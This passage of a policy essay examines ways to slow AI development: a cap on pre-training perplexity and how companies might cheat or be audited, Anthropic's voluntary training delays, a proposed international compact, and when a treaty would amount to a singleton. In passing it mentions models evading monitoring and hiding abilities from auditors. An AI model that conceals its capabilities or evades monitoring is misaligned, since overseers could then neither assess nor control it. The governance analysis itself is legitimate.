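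凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks that companies could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to make AI behave in unintended ways. He would also track the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

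A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that open-weight models at a fixed perplexity have improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies would put more effort into the methods it still allowed.

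Someone would also have to check for cheating. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but to find subtler ones they would have to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities it was hiding. This would give them access to some of the company's most valuable secrets. Pachocki acknowledges that competitors can learn where OpenAI stands even from published perplexity figures. Auditors could reduce the exposure by reporting only whether a company had complied, which would do for AI companies part of what Shulman's teams would do for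 states.

The reward for cheating might grow while the agreement held. Companies would keep discovering better training methods that they couldn't use under the limit, and whoever broke the agreement could use all of them at once. Larsen and colleagues expect that such a company could quickly get to where it would have been without a limit. They still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and because companies could improve the rules later.

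Anthropic has adopted some limits without requiring anyone else to agree. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic could fall behind its competitors as a result. But like the power that reserved only a tenth of its wealth for eudaemonic agents, a company may be able to sustain modest restraint for some time.

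AI companies are not top-level actors. Like the fishers of Alanya, American AI companies have a government above them, which could turn an agreement among them into law and punish companies that broke it. The American government could not do the same to a Chinese company, so limits that cover both countries need the consent of both governments.

Britain hopes to begin an agreement among governments during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four aims for the proposed "Manchester Compact". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

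The independent checks could help uncover hidden information. But the announcement proposes no limit on capability and no penalty, so a government could sign the compact, let its companies race, and risk little except its reputation. The members could follow the ozone treaty's example by refusing to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. This would make cheating less attractive, though perhaps not enough to deter a country that expected AI to make it dominant.

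### When an agreement becomes a singleton

The ozone treaty has neither of the powers that Bostrom requires of a singleton, since its members can leave and it covers only certain gases. If Shulman's joint teams could only report violations, they would not form a singleton either, because each state would keep its army and could expel the teams.

This would change if the teams could disable any member's weapons before it used them. No member could then defy the others or leave, whatever the treaty was called. Shulman says that scaling up joint inspection could produce a singleton. Assadi would likewise call an international body a world government once it could enforce its decisions directly.

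Part of the dispute is only about what to call a singleton. Suppose a hundred armed powers agreed to limit copying and kept the agreement for a million years. Someone using Bostrom's broad definition could call them a singleton, and Assadi could call them many actors with strong coordination, while both agreed on everything that happened.

They could still disagree about whether such an agreement would last while its members had the means to break it. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have less than a 1% chance of surviving for 500 years. For a 90% chance of surviving that long, its annual risk of collapse would have to be below about one in 4,700. A singleton could collapse too, through a coup or a flaw in its police, so the agreement's risk of failure should be compared with the singleton's. An agreement might also recover from a breach if nobody had gained too much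 in the meantime.

Assadi, who shares Bostrom's worry about a global tyranny, suggests that it may be better to promote coordination among independent powers than a world government. Members that kept their own armies could leave the agreement or resist a majority that abused it, but they could also use those armies to break it.
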